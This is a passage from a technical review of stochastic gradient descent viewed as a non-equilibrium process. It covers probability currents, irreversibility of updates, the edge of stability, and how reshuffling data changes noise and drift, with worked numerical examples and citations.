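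Chaudhari and Soatto split the downhill force −∇L into a part that the noise balances in the stationary state and a remainder j, which equals the current divided by the density. In the example, j is the velocity v, and it always points along the contours of Φ. A particle that followed j alone would go round one of these contours forever. They conclude that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, which they call limit cycles.

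This claim assumes that j has zero divergence, which is automatic in the quadratic valley but not in general. A limit cycle in the usual sense also attracts nearby paths, whereas in the example every ellipse is an orbit and none attracts its neighbours. Noise and the pull towards the minimum also affect the actual paths, and in the example they hide the rotation.

Chaudhari and Soatto also present a case with two wells in which the motion circles the saddle between them. They construct it by adding a rotating force to isotropic noise. That force is not the gradient of any loss, so the case illustrates what a strong current could do but is not evidence that SGD can produce one.

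### Looking for circulation in networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise covariance in small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR images. Its rank was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, and its eigenvalues barely changed during training. They also trained a network with 16 hidden units for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded its weights after each pass. The frequency spectrum of the weight changes had extra power at low frequencies, and the weights remained correlated with their values from much earlier.

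These results show that the noise is far from isotropic and that the weights do not move by simple Brownian motion, but they don't establish a current. *Conceptual and practical approaches for investigating irreversible processes* (Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a theorem that observing a single stationary Gaussian variable cannot distinguish equilibrium from non-equilibrium. Chaudhari and Soatto's test has this limitation because they analysed the spectrum and correlations of each weight separately and then averaged over weights. They also used momentum, which alone can make weights oscillate.

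Comparing the covariances of two weights at different times can detect the current. In the worked example, the covariance between θ₂ now and θ₁ one unit of time later is 0.25e⁻¹, or 0.092, while the covariance between θ₁ now and θ₂ one unit later is 0.25e⁻³, or 0.012. In equilibrium the two would be equal. *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* (2024) develops another test for linear processes. It adds up the area that a long path sweeps out in a plane, with opposite signs for the two directions of rotation. The example's path sweeps out a net clockwise area of 0.25 per unit of time, and an equilibrium path sweeps out no net area on average.

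Adhikari and colleagues applied the area test to SGD on a seven-weight network that fitted a noisy bell-shaped curve and a 490-weight linear classifier of handwritten digits. Over simulations of 10 million to 100 million steps, the area per step in each plane closely matched the value they calculated from the Hessian and the noise covariance. The entropy production also agreed with the theory, and the fluctuation theorems, which relate the probability of a path to that of its reverse, held. These results are direct evidence that the weights keep circulating after SGD without momentum has settled, but both networks were small, and the learning rates were low enough to keep the weights close to a minimum.

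In larger networks, Itin measured how much the curvature along a step changes from the step's start to its end. Swapping the start and end flips the sign of this change, so the average would be zero if training looked the same forwards and backwards in time. Itin found a non-zero average in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with momentum. This test cannot detect the loops in the worked example, because the curvature is constant in a quadratic valley. Itin also does not assume that every run had settled, so remaining drift could contribute to the non-zero average.

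### Momentum and continued movement

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training five image networks that had converged on ImageNet. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting weights grew as a power of the number of steps. That power is 1 for Brownian motion, and growth with any other power is called anomalous diffusion.

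They model SGD with momentum as a particle that has both a position and a velocity. With μ as the momentum coefficient, the particle's mass is η(1 + μ)/2 and its friction is 1 − μ. Raising μ from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles the mass and cuts the friction to a tenth. In a steep direction, the particle then overshoots the minimum and swings back. This happens when the curvature exceeds

(1 − μ)²/(2η(1 + μ))

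which is about 26 at their default settings of η = 0.0001 and μ = 0.9.

Kunin and colleagues plotted the position of ResNet-18's weights against their velocity along two eigenvectors of the Hessian and saw noisy clockwise rotations at different rates. The weights spread about equally far in the two directions, although the curvature differed by a factor of about six. This fits their assumption that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. They expect the many rotation rates in a deep network to have no common period, so the combined path never closes. If so, Chaudhari and Soatto's limit cycles are unlikely.

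In a system with momentum, rotation between position and velocity does not by itself rule out equilibrium, although Kunin and colleagues interpret it as broken detailed balance. A mass on a spring in a heat bath shows the same rotation in thermal equilibrium. Running a film of the mass backwards reverses both the order of its positions and the sign of its velocity, and the reversed motion is just as likely as the original. Itin also points out that testing reversibility with the sign of the momentum variable reversed is different from testing it with the sign unchanged. In Kunin and colleagues' model, the noise and the Hessian commute, so each direction behaves like a separate spring with its own temperature, and there is no circulation between weights.

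Momentum helps explain the anomalous diffusion. When Kunin and colleagues raised the learning rate, more directions oscillated, successive movements cancelled more often, and distance grew as a smaller power of the number of steps. They also estimated the total noise from a single run to predict the average step length at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, and the predictions matched the measurements.

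The weights' distance from their starting point can also keep growing without a current. At the default settings, the weights take about 1,000/h steps to settle in a flat direction with curvature h, which is a million steps for h = 0.001. Ten passes through ImageNet at a batch size of 256 take only about 50,000 steps. The loss can therefore level off while the weights are still spreading out along directions that barely affect it.

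### An exact stationary distribution

Approximating the valley as quadratic gives a Gaussian distribution but misses symmetries that many networks have. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study losses that stay the same when one weight u is multiplied by a positive number and another weight w is divided by the same number. In such a loss, gradient flow conserves u² − w². Isotropic noise makes this difference wander without limit. Under SGD it decays to zero, as in the last section's label-noise example. The decay rate is (η/B) times the variance of the per-example gradient with respect to the product uw.

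Using the resulting balance, u² = w², Ziyin and colleagues solve a diagonal linear network exactly. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, and the output is vx, where x is the input and v is the sum of the products of these pairs. The loss is (vx − y)². Let T = η/B, a = E[x²] and b = E[xy], with b positive, and let g(v) be the variance of vx² − xy over the data. If the weights do not collapse to zero, the stationary density of v is

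p(v) ∝ v^(−3/2) g(v)^(−1) exp( −(1/2T) ∫ (av − b)/(v g(v)) dv )

for positive v. This solves the continuous equation with the noise that the data actually produce, including its dependence on the weights.

A Gaussian centred on the best fit, v = b/a, misses several of its features:

- **A threshold for learning.** Near zero, noise multiplies v by random factors, and log v grows at an average rate of 4(b − T Var(xy)). If T exceeds b/Var(xy), all the weights shrink to zero.
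- **Less variation at higher noise.** A Gaussian approximation makes the variance of v proportional to T. In the exact solution, the variance falls to zero as T approaches the threshold.
- **Slowly falling tails.** For large v, the density falls as v^(−7/2), whatever the learning rate and batch size.
- **Dependence on the start.** Weights that start at exactly zero stay there, so the stationary distribution is not unique.

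The threshold can lie within the range of ordinary learning rates. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian and y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Then b = 1 and Var(xy) = 102, so the threshold is about 0.0098. With a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.02, the theory predicts that the network learns nothing, although the best v is 1. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 1 and T = 0.01, the network does learn, but the most probable v is about 0.97.

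The balance also undermines the use of SGD as a Bayesian sampler. A posterior with a Gaussian prior gives positive density to every setting of the weights, but SGD ends up only where u² = w² for each pair, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that sampling a posterior with SGD may first require removing such symmetries from the loss.

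Although they call the threshold a non-equilibrium phase transition, their solution has no circulating current. Once the weights have balanced, the weights move only along a one-dimensional curve, where a stationary current cannot circulate. The weights' distribution can therefore be far from both the Gaussian and the Gibbs distribution even though their remaining motion is reversible.

### Do the currents help training?

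In the quadratic valley, circulation does not change the average loss. The average loss above the minimum is η Tr C/(4B), or equivalently ½ Tr D, which doesn't depend on the correlation between the noise in different directions. In the worked example, this excess loss is 1 with or without circulation. Circulation also doesn't change how fast the average position approaches the minimum, because those rates depend only on H.

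Researchers who design sampling algorithms use currents to speed up convergence, as Chaudhari and Soatto note. The algorithms include a circulating force that leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. In the worked example, the slowest rate of approach is 1 with the current and 0.89 for a reversible process with the same D and S, so the current gives a 12% advantage. But removing the current this way means replacing the force −Hθ with −DS⁻¹θ, which is no longer the negative gradient of the loss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether SGD would train more slowly without its current.

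The proposed benefits for generalisation are more speculative. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that small batches and high learning rates drive SGD further from equilibrium and also tend to produce networks that do better on new data. They take this to suggest that non-equilibrium behaviour is crucial to good generalisation. This is a correlation, and they do not test the current separately from the amount of noise. In the quadratic valley, a higher η/B enlarges the loops without raising the entropy production rate, so their argument would have to rely on effects outside that model.

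*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) suggests that the current makes the weights more likely to move from one minimum to another. This is plausible for some landscapes, but the paper only states it as an expectation. A current runs along contours of the stationary density, so it doesn't necessarily carry the weights towards a barrier.

Some behaviour that looks like an effect of currents also occurs without them. Adhikari and colleagues built an "earthquake model", in which each step uses the full gradient at a randomly shifted point. Near a minimum, its noise covariance is proportional to H², which commutes with H, so the current is zero. The weights still vary more in steep directions than in flat ones, as they do in some SGD experiments. To isolate the effect of a current, an experiment would have to change the circulation while keeping the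 stationary distribution fixed, and compare how often the weights leave a minimum or how well the network performs on new data.

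## Can a single batch update be undone?

In continuous time, a single weight can settle only into equilibrium. SGD's actual steps can be irreversible even with one weight, as the two-example toy case from the first section shows. With a batch size of one and η = 0.1, each step uses the loss ½(θ − x)², where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The update is

θ → 0.9θ + 0.1x

The weight can move from 0 to 0.1, but from 0.1 it can move only to 0.19 or −0.01, so the step back to 0 has probability zero. Almost all other steps are also impossible to reverse in one update. The only exceptions are the steps from 1/19 to −1/19 and from −1/19 to 1/19, and those that keep the weight at exactly 1 or −1. In the long run, the weight has zero probability of being at any of these four points.

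### Absolute irreversibility

Because the reverse step has probability zero, the toy chain's entropy production is infinite, like that of the one-way ring. You can tell from two successive positions of the weight whether they are in forward or reverse order, because in forward order the later position minus 0.9 times the earlier one is always 0.1 or −0.1. But the stochastic differential equation for the same toy case has zero entropy production.

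Murashita, Funo and Ueda (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Equalities in Absolutely Irreversible Processes*, call a process absolutely irreversible if some paths are possible in the time-reversed process but impossible in the original. One of their examples is a single-particle gas that starts on the left side of a box and spreads out when a wall is removed. The reversed process starts with the particle anywhere in the box and puts the wall back. If the wall is in the middle, half the time this traps the particle on the right, where no forward path starts. When a share q of the reversed paths has no forward counterpart, the average entropy production is at least −ln(1 − q). This bound is ln 2 for the box, where q = 1/2, and infinite for the toy chain in its stationary state, where q = 1.

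Real networks have the same problem. Ziyin and colleagues point out that with a finite dataset, each step can reach only a finite number of points, and the reverse step often has zero probability.

The toy chain's entropy production is infinite because its noise takes only two values. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, since the entropy production is infinite at every η above zero. If a Gaussian random number with the same mean and variance replaces x, every step back has some probability, because a Gaussian step can land anywhere. The chain then becomes exactly reversible, because noise and curvature always commute when there is only one weight. The continuous equation also replaces the two-valued noise with Gaussian noise. Li, Tai and E's guarantee for the equation still holds, but it covers averages of smooth functions of the weights, not which exact paths are possible.

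Gaussian noise does not always make an update reversible. In a scale-invariant network with weight decay, each step multiplies the weight vector w by 1 − γ and adds a displacement perpendicular to w. The new vector w′ therefore satisfies w·w′ = (1 − γ)|w|². The reverse step would need w·w′ = (1 − γ)|w′|², which is possible only if the two vectors have the same length. Itin uses this constraint to show that transitions between successive states are infinitely irreversible whenever the length can change.

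Noise that varies with position causes a milder problem. Katsoulakis, Pantazis and Rey-Bellet (2012), in *Measuring the Irreversibility of Numerical Schemes for Reversible Stochastic Differential Equations*, studied simulations that approximate a reversible continuous process with short steps and Gaussian kicks. If the noise has constant strength, the entropy production rate falls with the square of the step length. If the strength depends on position, the rate for the simplest scheme stays above a positive bound however short the steps are. This is because the strength of each kick depends on where the step starts, so a step out of a noisy region and the step back into it draw on different distributions. These results assume that the noise per unit time stays fixed, whereas lowering η in SGD also weakens the noise. They still show that a sequence of discrete processes can approach a reversible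 one without becoming reversible.

An update can be irreversible without destroying information. Anyone who knows the new weight and the example can calculate the old weight as (θ − 0.1x)/0.9. The update is irreversible because SGD never takes the step from the new weight back to the old one. SGD also normally discards the batch, and erasing that data takes additional energy.

### The effect of a finite step

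An obvious way to try to undo an update is to repeat it with the sign reversed. In the toy case, a step from 0 with x = 1 leads to 0.1. The gradient there is −0.9 instead of −1, so the reversed step takes the weight back by only 0.09, to 0.01. For a general loss, one step forward and one step back leads to

θ − η∇L(θ) + η∇L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≈ θ − η²H∇L(θ)

The vector H∇L is the gradient of ½|∇L|², so the round trip moves the weights slightly towards a smaller gradient.

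The same vector appears in backward error analysis, which looks for the continuous flow that discrete steps actually follow. Suppose the flow is dθ/dt = −∇L − ηF, with F unknown. Expanding to second order, it moves the weights in a time η by

−η∇L − η²F + ½η²H∇L

A gradient descent step moves them by −η∇L. The two agree if F = ½H∇L, which is the gradient of ¼|∇L|². To first order in η, gradient descent therefore follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

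L + (η/4)|∇L|²

For a bowl with curvature 1 and η = 0.1, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9. Gradient flow on L multiplies it by 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

Putting the modified loss into a Gibbs distribution gives the wrong fluctuations, although Ziyin and colleagues call it an effective free energy. Itin shows that, with Gaussian noise, the distribution along each direction in a bowl is, to first order, the Gibbs distribution of L − (η/4)|∇L|², where the correction term has the opposite sign from the one in the modified loss. In the toy case, the modified loss gives a variance of 0.0476, which is further from the exact 0.0526 than the small-step value of 0.05. This is because a continuous equation that matches the steps needs a noise variance about 11% larger as well as a pull about 5% stronger.

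### Four measures of irreversibility

Ziyin and colleagues prove that four measures of irreversibility all equal (η/4)|U|² to leading order, where U is the direction of the update. For SGD, U is the batch gradient. The measures come from:

- the difference between a discrete step and the continuous flow over the same time;
- the correction needed to replace one step with two half-steps, added up over repeated halvings, which gives η|U|² times 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4;
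- the distance by which a step forward and a step back miss the starting point;
- the entropy production of a step with a small amount of added Gaussian noise.

The added noise, which Ziyin and colleagues call virtual, keeps the entropy production finite. If the toy weight has just moved from 0 to 0.1 with x = 1, returning it to 0 with the same example takes noise of −0.19. Of this, −0.1 covers the distance and −0.09 cancels the next step, which would move the weight further from 0. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the log-ratio of the probability densities for the forward and return moves is 0.19²/(2σ²), or about 180 at σ = 0.01. This ratio grows without limit as σ shrinks, so Ziyin and colleagues multiply it by σ² before letting σ go to zero. The limit is 2η²|U|² to leading order.

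This measure applies to one fixed example, as they acknowledge. SGD could return using the other example, which moves the weight from 0.1 to −0.01, so the noise has to supply only 0.01. The log-ratio is then about 0.5 instead of 180. The measure also can't test for equilibrium. It gives the two-valued toy chain and its reversible Gaussian counterpart the same score because they have the same average |U|², although the toy chain has infinite entropy production and its counterpart has none.

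To check the agreement, Ziyin and colleagues evaluated all four measures at a random point of a quadratic loss. They coincided at small η and separated as η grew. This confirms the algebra in a case that satisfies every assumption. The calculation for a single weight, with curvature 1 and θ = 1, shows how they separate:

| Measure | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step against flow | 0.024 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
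| Two half-steps | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Forward and back | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Entropy production with added noise | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0 |

At η = 2, the step moves the weight from 1 to −1, and an ordinary second step moves it back to 1. The entropy measure is therefore zero, but the forward-and-back measure is at its largest.

The correction (η/4)|∇L|² also changes the symmetries of training. It depends on the gradient's length, so it keeps symmetries that preserve lengths, such as rotations of weight space and exchanges of identical hidden units, but it generally breaks scaling symmetries. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² stays the same when u doubles and v halves, but its squared gradient, (uv − 1)²(u² + v²), does not. For a given product uv, the correction is smallest when u² = v². Gradient flow would conserve u² − v², but the modified flow shrinks it by a factor of about 1 − η²r²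 per step, where r is the error. The discrete update in the earlier label-noise example has the same factor.

The proof assumes a smooth update rule, a small η and a fixed number of steps. It also requires the matrix of derivatives of U to be symmetric. The matrix is symmetric when U is a gradient, but it need not be for the updates of Adam or SGD with momentum.

Ziyin and colleagues then average (η/4)|U|² over batches and conclude that training moves toward weights where the average squared update, including its noise, is small. This doesn't follow from the expansion when each batch is freshly drawn. Over two steps, the first update changes the second batch's gradient by −η times the second batch's Hessian times the first batch's gradient. Because the batches are independent, the average change is −ηH∇L, with no contribution from the noise. SGD can still favour regions with little noise,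 but by a different mechanism, in which weights collect where their random steps are short.

### Lower fluctuations at a higher learning rate

The evidence from neural networks is an experiment in which Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. They replaced 5% of the target tokens at random so that the noise would persist. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, they multiplied the rate by 5, left it unchanged or divided it by 5, and trained for another 1,000 steps. They measured the squared length of each update divided by η. A thermal picture would predict that this quantity is higher at the higher learning rate. It was higher in a linear model with 256 weights, but lower in the transformer.

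Their explanation is that the linear model has only one minimum, while the transformer has many minima and flat directions, so it can move to a region where updates are smaller. The effect is striking because if Adam's normalised steps had stayed the same, a fivefold increase in η would have raised the measured quantity fivefold.

Another possible explanation is the way Adam scales its updates. It divides them by a running average of gradient sizes, which covers about the last 1,000 steps with the settings used here. If the higher learning rate makes the gradients shrink faster, the divisor stays large for a while and the updates shrink too. A comparison at equal loss, or with plain SGD, would help separate the explanations.

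### The edge of stability

All of these expansions require ηh to be small, where h is the curvature, but ηh often becomes large during training. On a quadratic loss, a gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that training on the full dataset tends to reach this limit. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of H, rises to 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe one run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* in which a vision transformer with η = 0.01 reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. Why the sharpness rises remains unexplained.

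The reason the weights don't diverge, which Alex Damian and colleagues worked out in 2023, appears in the third-order terms of the loss. Let u be the direction of greatest curvature, S the sharpness and x the current displacement along u from the average position θ̄. The gradient is then

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The displacement changes sign at every step, so the middle term averages out. The last term still has a net effect because x² is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. As the oscillation grows, this push lowers the sharpness below 2/η. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

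The loss ½(uv − 1)², with weights u and v, shows the mechanism. At η = 0.5 the curvature limit is 4, and the minimum at u = 2, v = ½ has a curvature of 4.25. A small error changes sign and grows by about 12% at each step. The growing error shrinks u² − v², which lowers the curvature until it is below 4. The error then fades, and the weights settle at a flatter minimum.

Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

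dθ/dt = −∇L − ½s²∇S

Here s² is the average of x². The central flow uses the value of s² that keeps the sharpness at 2/η, which amounts to removing the part of −∇L that would raise the sharpness. In tests on several architectures, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent for long periods, and the predicted s² matched the size of the oscillations. Gradient flow on L drifted away from gradient descent once training reached the edge of stability. Adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss kept gradient flow slightly closer before that point but did not prevent the drift afterward.

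The original derivation of the central flow was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived it by a perturbative method. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, which lets the oscillation lag behind the sharpness. It therefore reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η before it settles, which the central flow leaves out.

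No small-step equilibrium theory can describe the edge of stability. As *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* notes, the sharpness always stays below 2/η when η goes to zero, so the limit that produces the continuous equation also removes the edge. In a quadratic bowl of curvature h, a gradient step at ηh = 2 takes θ to −θ, while the modified flow takes it to 0.018θ, because a flow can't cross a minimum. With noise, the variance in the bowl is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times the small-step value. This factor is 20 at ηh = 1.9 and infinite at 2, so the bowl has no stationary state at the edge. Equilibrium theories also treat the curvature as a fixed property of the landscape, but here the learning rate sets it. Even when the sharpness is constant, the weights keep moving and the loss keeps falling, so training is not in a stationary state.

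### The edge with small batches

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E|g_B|²

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of a single batch's loss. It measures the average curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own batch.

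Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two training examples, one with loss hθ² and the other with zero loss everywhere. The full loss is then ½hθ², which has curvature h. With a batch size of one, each step either multiplies θ by 1 − 2ηh or leaves it unchanged. The average of θ² shrinks only if h is below 1/η, half the limit for the full batch. The batch sharpness is 2h, so it reaches 2/η at this point. Even with the exact noise covariance at every θ, the stochastic differential equation gives a limit of h = 2/η, twice the correct value.

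Andreyev and Beneventano trained three types of image network on subsets of CIFAR-10, and batch sharpness rose to about 2/η across batch sizes and learning rates (η). Raising η or reducing the batch size partway through training made the loss spike before batch sharpness settled at its new limit. The full loss's sharpness was below 2/η before and after these changes, so it can't explain the spikes. With real batches or random reweighting of the examples, the full loss's sharpness levelled off well below 2/η. It did not do so when they ran full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, either isotropic or independent for each weight. Their experiments cover only image classification, without momentum or Adam.

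Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer a mechanism for the lower sharpness. At the edge, the oscillation has to be just large enough to cancel the rise in sharpness. Gradient noise supplies part of that oscillation, so the balance occurs at a lower curvature. The predicted gap below 2/η is

ηbv/(4a)

where a is the rate at which training raises the sharpness, b is the strength of the restoring push and v is the noise variance along the direction of greatest curvature. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement for several image networks on CIFAR-10.

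The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Since v is proportional to 1/B, the formula implies a gap proportional to 1/B if a and b stay fixed, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law, possibly because a and b depend on the path that training takes. The formula also depends only on the noise variance along one direction, so added Gaussian noise should lower the sharpness too. Isotropic noise may have failed to do so because its variance is spread over all directions, with little in the steepest one. Matching its variance in that direction to that of the batch noise would test this directly.

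## Does it matter whether examples are redrawn, reshuffled or seen once?

Most of the theory so far assumes that SGD draws every batch independently from the whole dataset, but training code rarely does this. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, notes that the widely used libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow reshuffle by default. They shuffle the examples, go through all of them once and then shuffle again. Each pass is an epoch. Developers of large language models often stop after one epoch because their datasets are so large.

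### The same two examples, fed in different ways

The toy case shows how much the choice can matter. With η = 0.1, each step is θ → 0.9θ + 0.1x, where x is +1 or −1. If SGD draws x independently each time, the next weight depends only on the current weight and the new draw, so the successive weights form a Markov chain. Their stationary variance is η/(2 − η), or about 0.053.

With reshuffling, each epoch uses +1 and −1 once, in random order, so the second step has to use whichever example is left. From a weight of 0.1 at the start of an epoch, SGD can move to 0.19 or −0.01. But if it reached 0.1 by using +1 in the first step of an epoch, it can move only to −0.01. The weights alone therefore don't form a Markov chain.

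They do form one if we look only at the ends of epochs, because each shuffle is independent of the last. Over a whole epoch, the update is

θ → 0.81θ ± 0.01

The first example moves the weight by 0.1, the next step shrinks that displacement to 0.09, and the second example pushes the weight back by 0.1, leaving a displacement of only 0.01. The variance at epoch ends is η⁴/(1 − (1 − η)⁴), or 0.0003, which is about 180 times smaller than with independent draws. Halfway through an epoch, it is 0.010. The distribution therefore keeps changing from step to step but repeats every epoch.

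Some programs shuffle the examples once and then keep that order. In the toy case, this removes all randomness after the first shuffle, and the weight converges from any starting point to a true limit cycle, alternating between 1/19 and −1/19.

If each x is a new, independent example, equally likely to be +1 or −1, the chain is the same as with independent draws from two stored examples. The variance is again 0.053, and nobody could tell from the path of the weight which source supplied the data.

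| | Redrawn at each step | Reshuffled each epoch | One pass over fresh, independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights alone form a Markov chain? | Yes | Only from one epoch end to the next | Yes |
| Can a stationary state exist at a fixed learning rate? | Yes | Yes, if observed at the same point of each epoch | Yes, but the data may run out first |
| What is the noise like? | Independent between steps | Nearly cancels over an epoch | Independent between steps, relative to the loss on the whole population |

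### Noise that cancels over an epoch

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out the cancellation for an epoch of M batches. If the weights stayed fixed, the batch gradients of one epoch would average to the full gradient, so their errors would sum to zero. Any two of those errors therefore have a correlation of −1/(M − 1). Two steps that are j apart belong to the same epoch with probability (M − j)/M, which makes the correlation between them

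−(M − j)/(M(M − 1))

for j from 1 to M. With 1,000 batches per epoch, this is never stronger than −0.001. But each step has such a correlation with many earlier and later steps, and together they add up to −1, which exactly offsets the noise's correlation with itself.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights retain a kick. In a direction with curvature h, a kick fades over about 1/(ηh) steps. In a steep direction, it fades long before the rest of the epoch can compensate for it, so the variance is ηc/(2Bh), as with independent draws. In a flat direction, the weight wanders away during an epoch and returns almost to where it started. Its variance, averaged over all steps, is then about

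η²cM/(6B)

The two formulas agree at h = 3/(ηM), which is the crossover between the two kinds of direction. Momentum μ multiplies this crossover curvature by 1 − μ.

The valley in the section on gradient noise has a curvature of 1 across it and 0.01 along it, with noise proportional to the curvature. At η = 0.1 and B = 32, independent draws give a variance of 0.0016 in both directions. Reshuffling with 100 batches per epoch puts the crossover at a curvature of 0.3. The variance then falls slightly across the valley, to about 0.0014, but drops to 0.00005 along it.

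### The inverse variance–flatness relation

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that the weights of trained networks varied least in flat directions, where a thermal particle would vary most. In their main example, they followed 2,500 weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier over ten epochs and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which the path varies most. For each direction they measured the flatness F, the width of the region in which the loss stays below e times its value at the solution. The variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴. Since curvature is roughly proportional to F⁻², the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. In a thermal system, the variance would grow as F².

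In their explanation, each batch's loss has its own minimum and pulls the weights towards it. This pull is weaker in flat directions, so the noise there is weaker too. The explanation predicts a variance proportional to F⁻², a weaker dependence than they measured. It also assumes that the weights have had too little time to respond to the pull of the full loss. The variance then measures how far the weights diffused during the observation, which is not a property of a stationary state. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives the relation for linear networks.

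Kühn and Rosenow proposed another explanation. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, reshuffling makes the variance proportional to the curvature below the crossover and constant above it. They tested this on a version of LeNet with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum. After training, they held the learning rate fixed for 20 more epochs of 1,000 batches each and measured the variance along the 5,000 directions of greatest curvature. Only about 35 of these directions lay above the crossover. Below it, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. The measured correlations of the noise also matched the formula.

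They repeated the measurement with examples drawn independently. The correlations disappeared, and the variance stayed constant over a much wider range of curvatures. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, which they attribute to observing only 20,000 steps. This control is good evidence that reshuffling causes most of the effect in their network, although a short observation alone can produce a similar pattern. They also had to subtract a steady drift of the weights, so the network had not fully settled.

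PCA accounts for part of the steeper relation that Feng and Tu found. Kühn and Rosenow simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions with the same curvature and noise in every direction. Yet over 12,000 steps, PCA found large differences in variance, because it selects the directions in which that run happened to vary most. In the first layer of LeNet, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.02 along the Hessian's eigenvectors, but 1.54 along the PCA directions.

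The relation between variance and curvature doesn't require a probability current either, as the earthquake model of Adhikari and colleagues shows. Each step in that model uses the gradient at a randomly shifted point. If the shifts have standard deviation ζ in every direction and the steps are small, the variance is ηζ²h/2, which is proportional to the curvature h. The stationary state is an equilibrium, but its energy is ½θᵀH⁻¹θ, which is steepest in the directions where the loss is flattest. More variance in steep directions of the loss is therefore evidence against a Gibbs distribution for the loss, but not against equilibrium.

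### The drift that reshuffling adds

Reshuffling also changes where the weights go on average. Each batch leaves out the examples that SGD has just used, so the noise in one batch affects the average of the next step, which doesn't happen with independent draws.

Suppose two examples have losses ¾(θ − 1)² and ¼(θ + 3)². The full loss is their average, ½θ² + 1.5, which is smallest at θ = 0. With η = 0.1 and a batch size of one, independent draws give θ a long-run average of exactly 0. A reshuffled epoch takes θ to 0.8075θ − 0.0075 in one order and to 0.8075θ + 0.0225 in the other, so the average θ at the end of an epoch settles at 0.039. Reshuffling therefore shifts θ towards values where the two examples' gradients are more alike.

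The formula that Adhikari and colleagues derive for the average movement over an epoch contains the same effect for general losses. Apart from the usual effect of taking finite steps, reshuffled SGD descends not L but approximately

L + (η/4B) Tr C

so it favours weights at which the gradient noise is low. In the example, this loss has its minimum at 0.037. The extra term is the noise part of the penalty that Ziyin and colleagues proposed for SGD in general. Their conclusion does not follow for independent draws, but it does hold for reshuffled batches.

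When Adhikari and colleagues trained their seven-weight regression network, the centre of the weight distribution moved by the predicted amount. Reshuffled training still ended closer to the true minimum on average, because its weights were much less spread out. At epoch ends, the covariances were almost 10,000 times smaller than with independent draws, both in this network and in the digit classifier. In a direction with curvature h, their theory gives a ratio of reshuffled to independent covariance of (ηMh)²/12, so a reduction of that size corresponds to an ηMh of about 0.035.

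They found circulating currents under both schemes. This fits their diffusion matrix for whole epochs, which is proportional to HDH, where D is the diffusion matrix for independent draws. HDH commutes with H exactly when D does, so to this order of approximation, a network that reaches equilibrium under one scheme also reaches it under the other.

The two schemes have the same entropy production per unit of time. Apart from an overall scale, replacing D by HDH amounts to changing coordinates from θ to Hθ, and Godrèche and Luck showed that such changes don't affect entropy production. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 3, the rate is 1/3 for both. Reshuffling can therefore shrink the fluctuations at epoch ends by a factor of ten thousand without bringing the process any closer to equilibrium.

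These approximations require ηMh to be small. Beneventano lists values of ηM from 0.004 to 470 for common image-classification set-ups, so the condition often fails in steep directions. His own analysis allows large ηMh, as long as the weights move little during an epoch. He finds that the extra drift acts mainly in flat directions, and that in steep ones the average path is the same as with independent draws. This matches Kühn and Rosenow's division of directions by curvature.

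The drift may also help SGD leave saddle points, where the full gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. With independent draws, SGD relies on random movement to find that direction, while reshuffling can add a steady push. If the curvature in the downhill direction is −λ, Beneventano estimates that escape takes a number of epochs proportional to 1/λ, compared with an earlier bound of λ^(−3.5) steps for independent draws. This favours reshuffling when λ is very small, but an epoch can contain thousands of steps, and the push must point at least partly downhill.

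### A sampler that uses reshuffling

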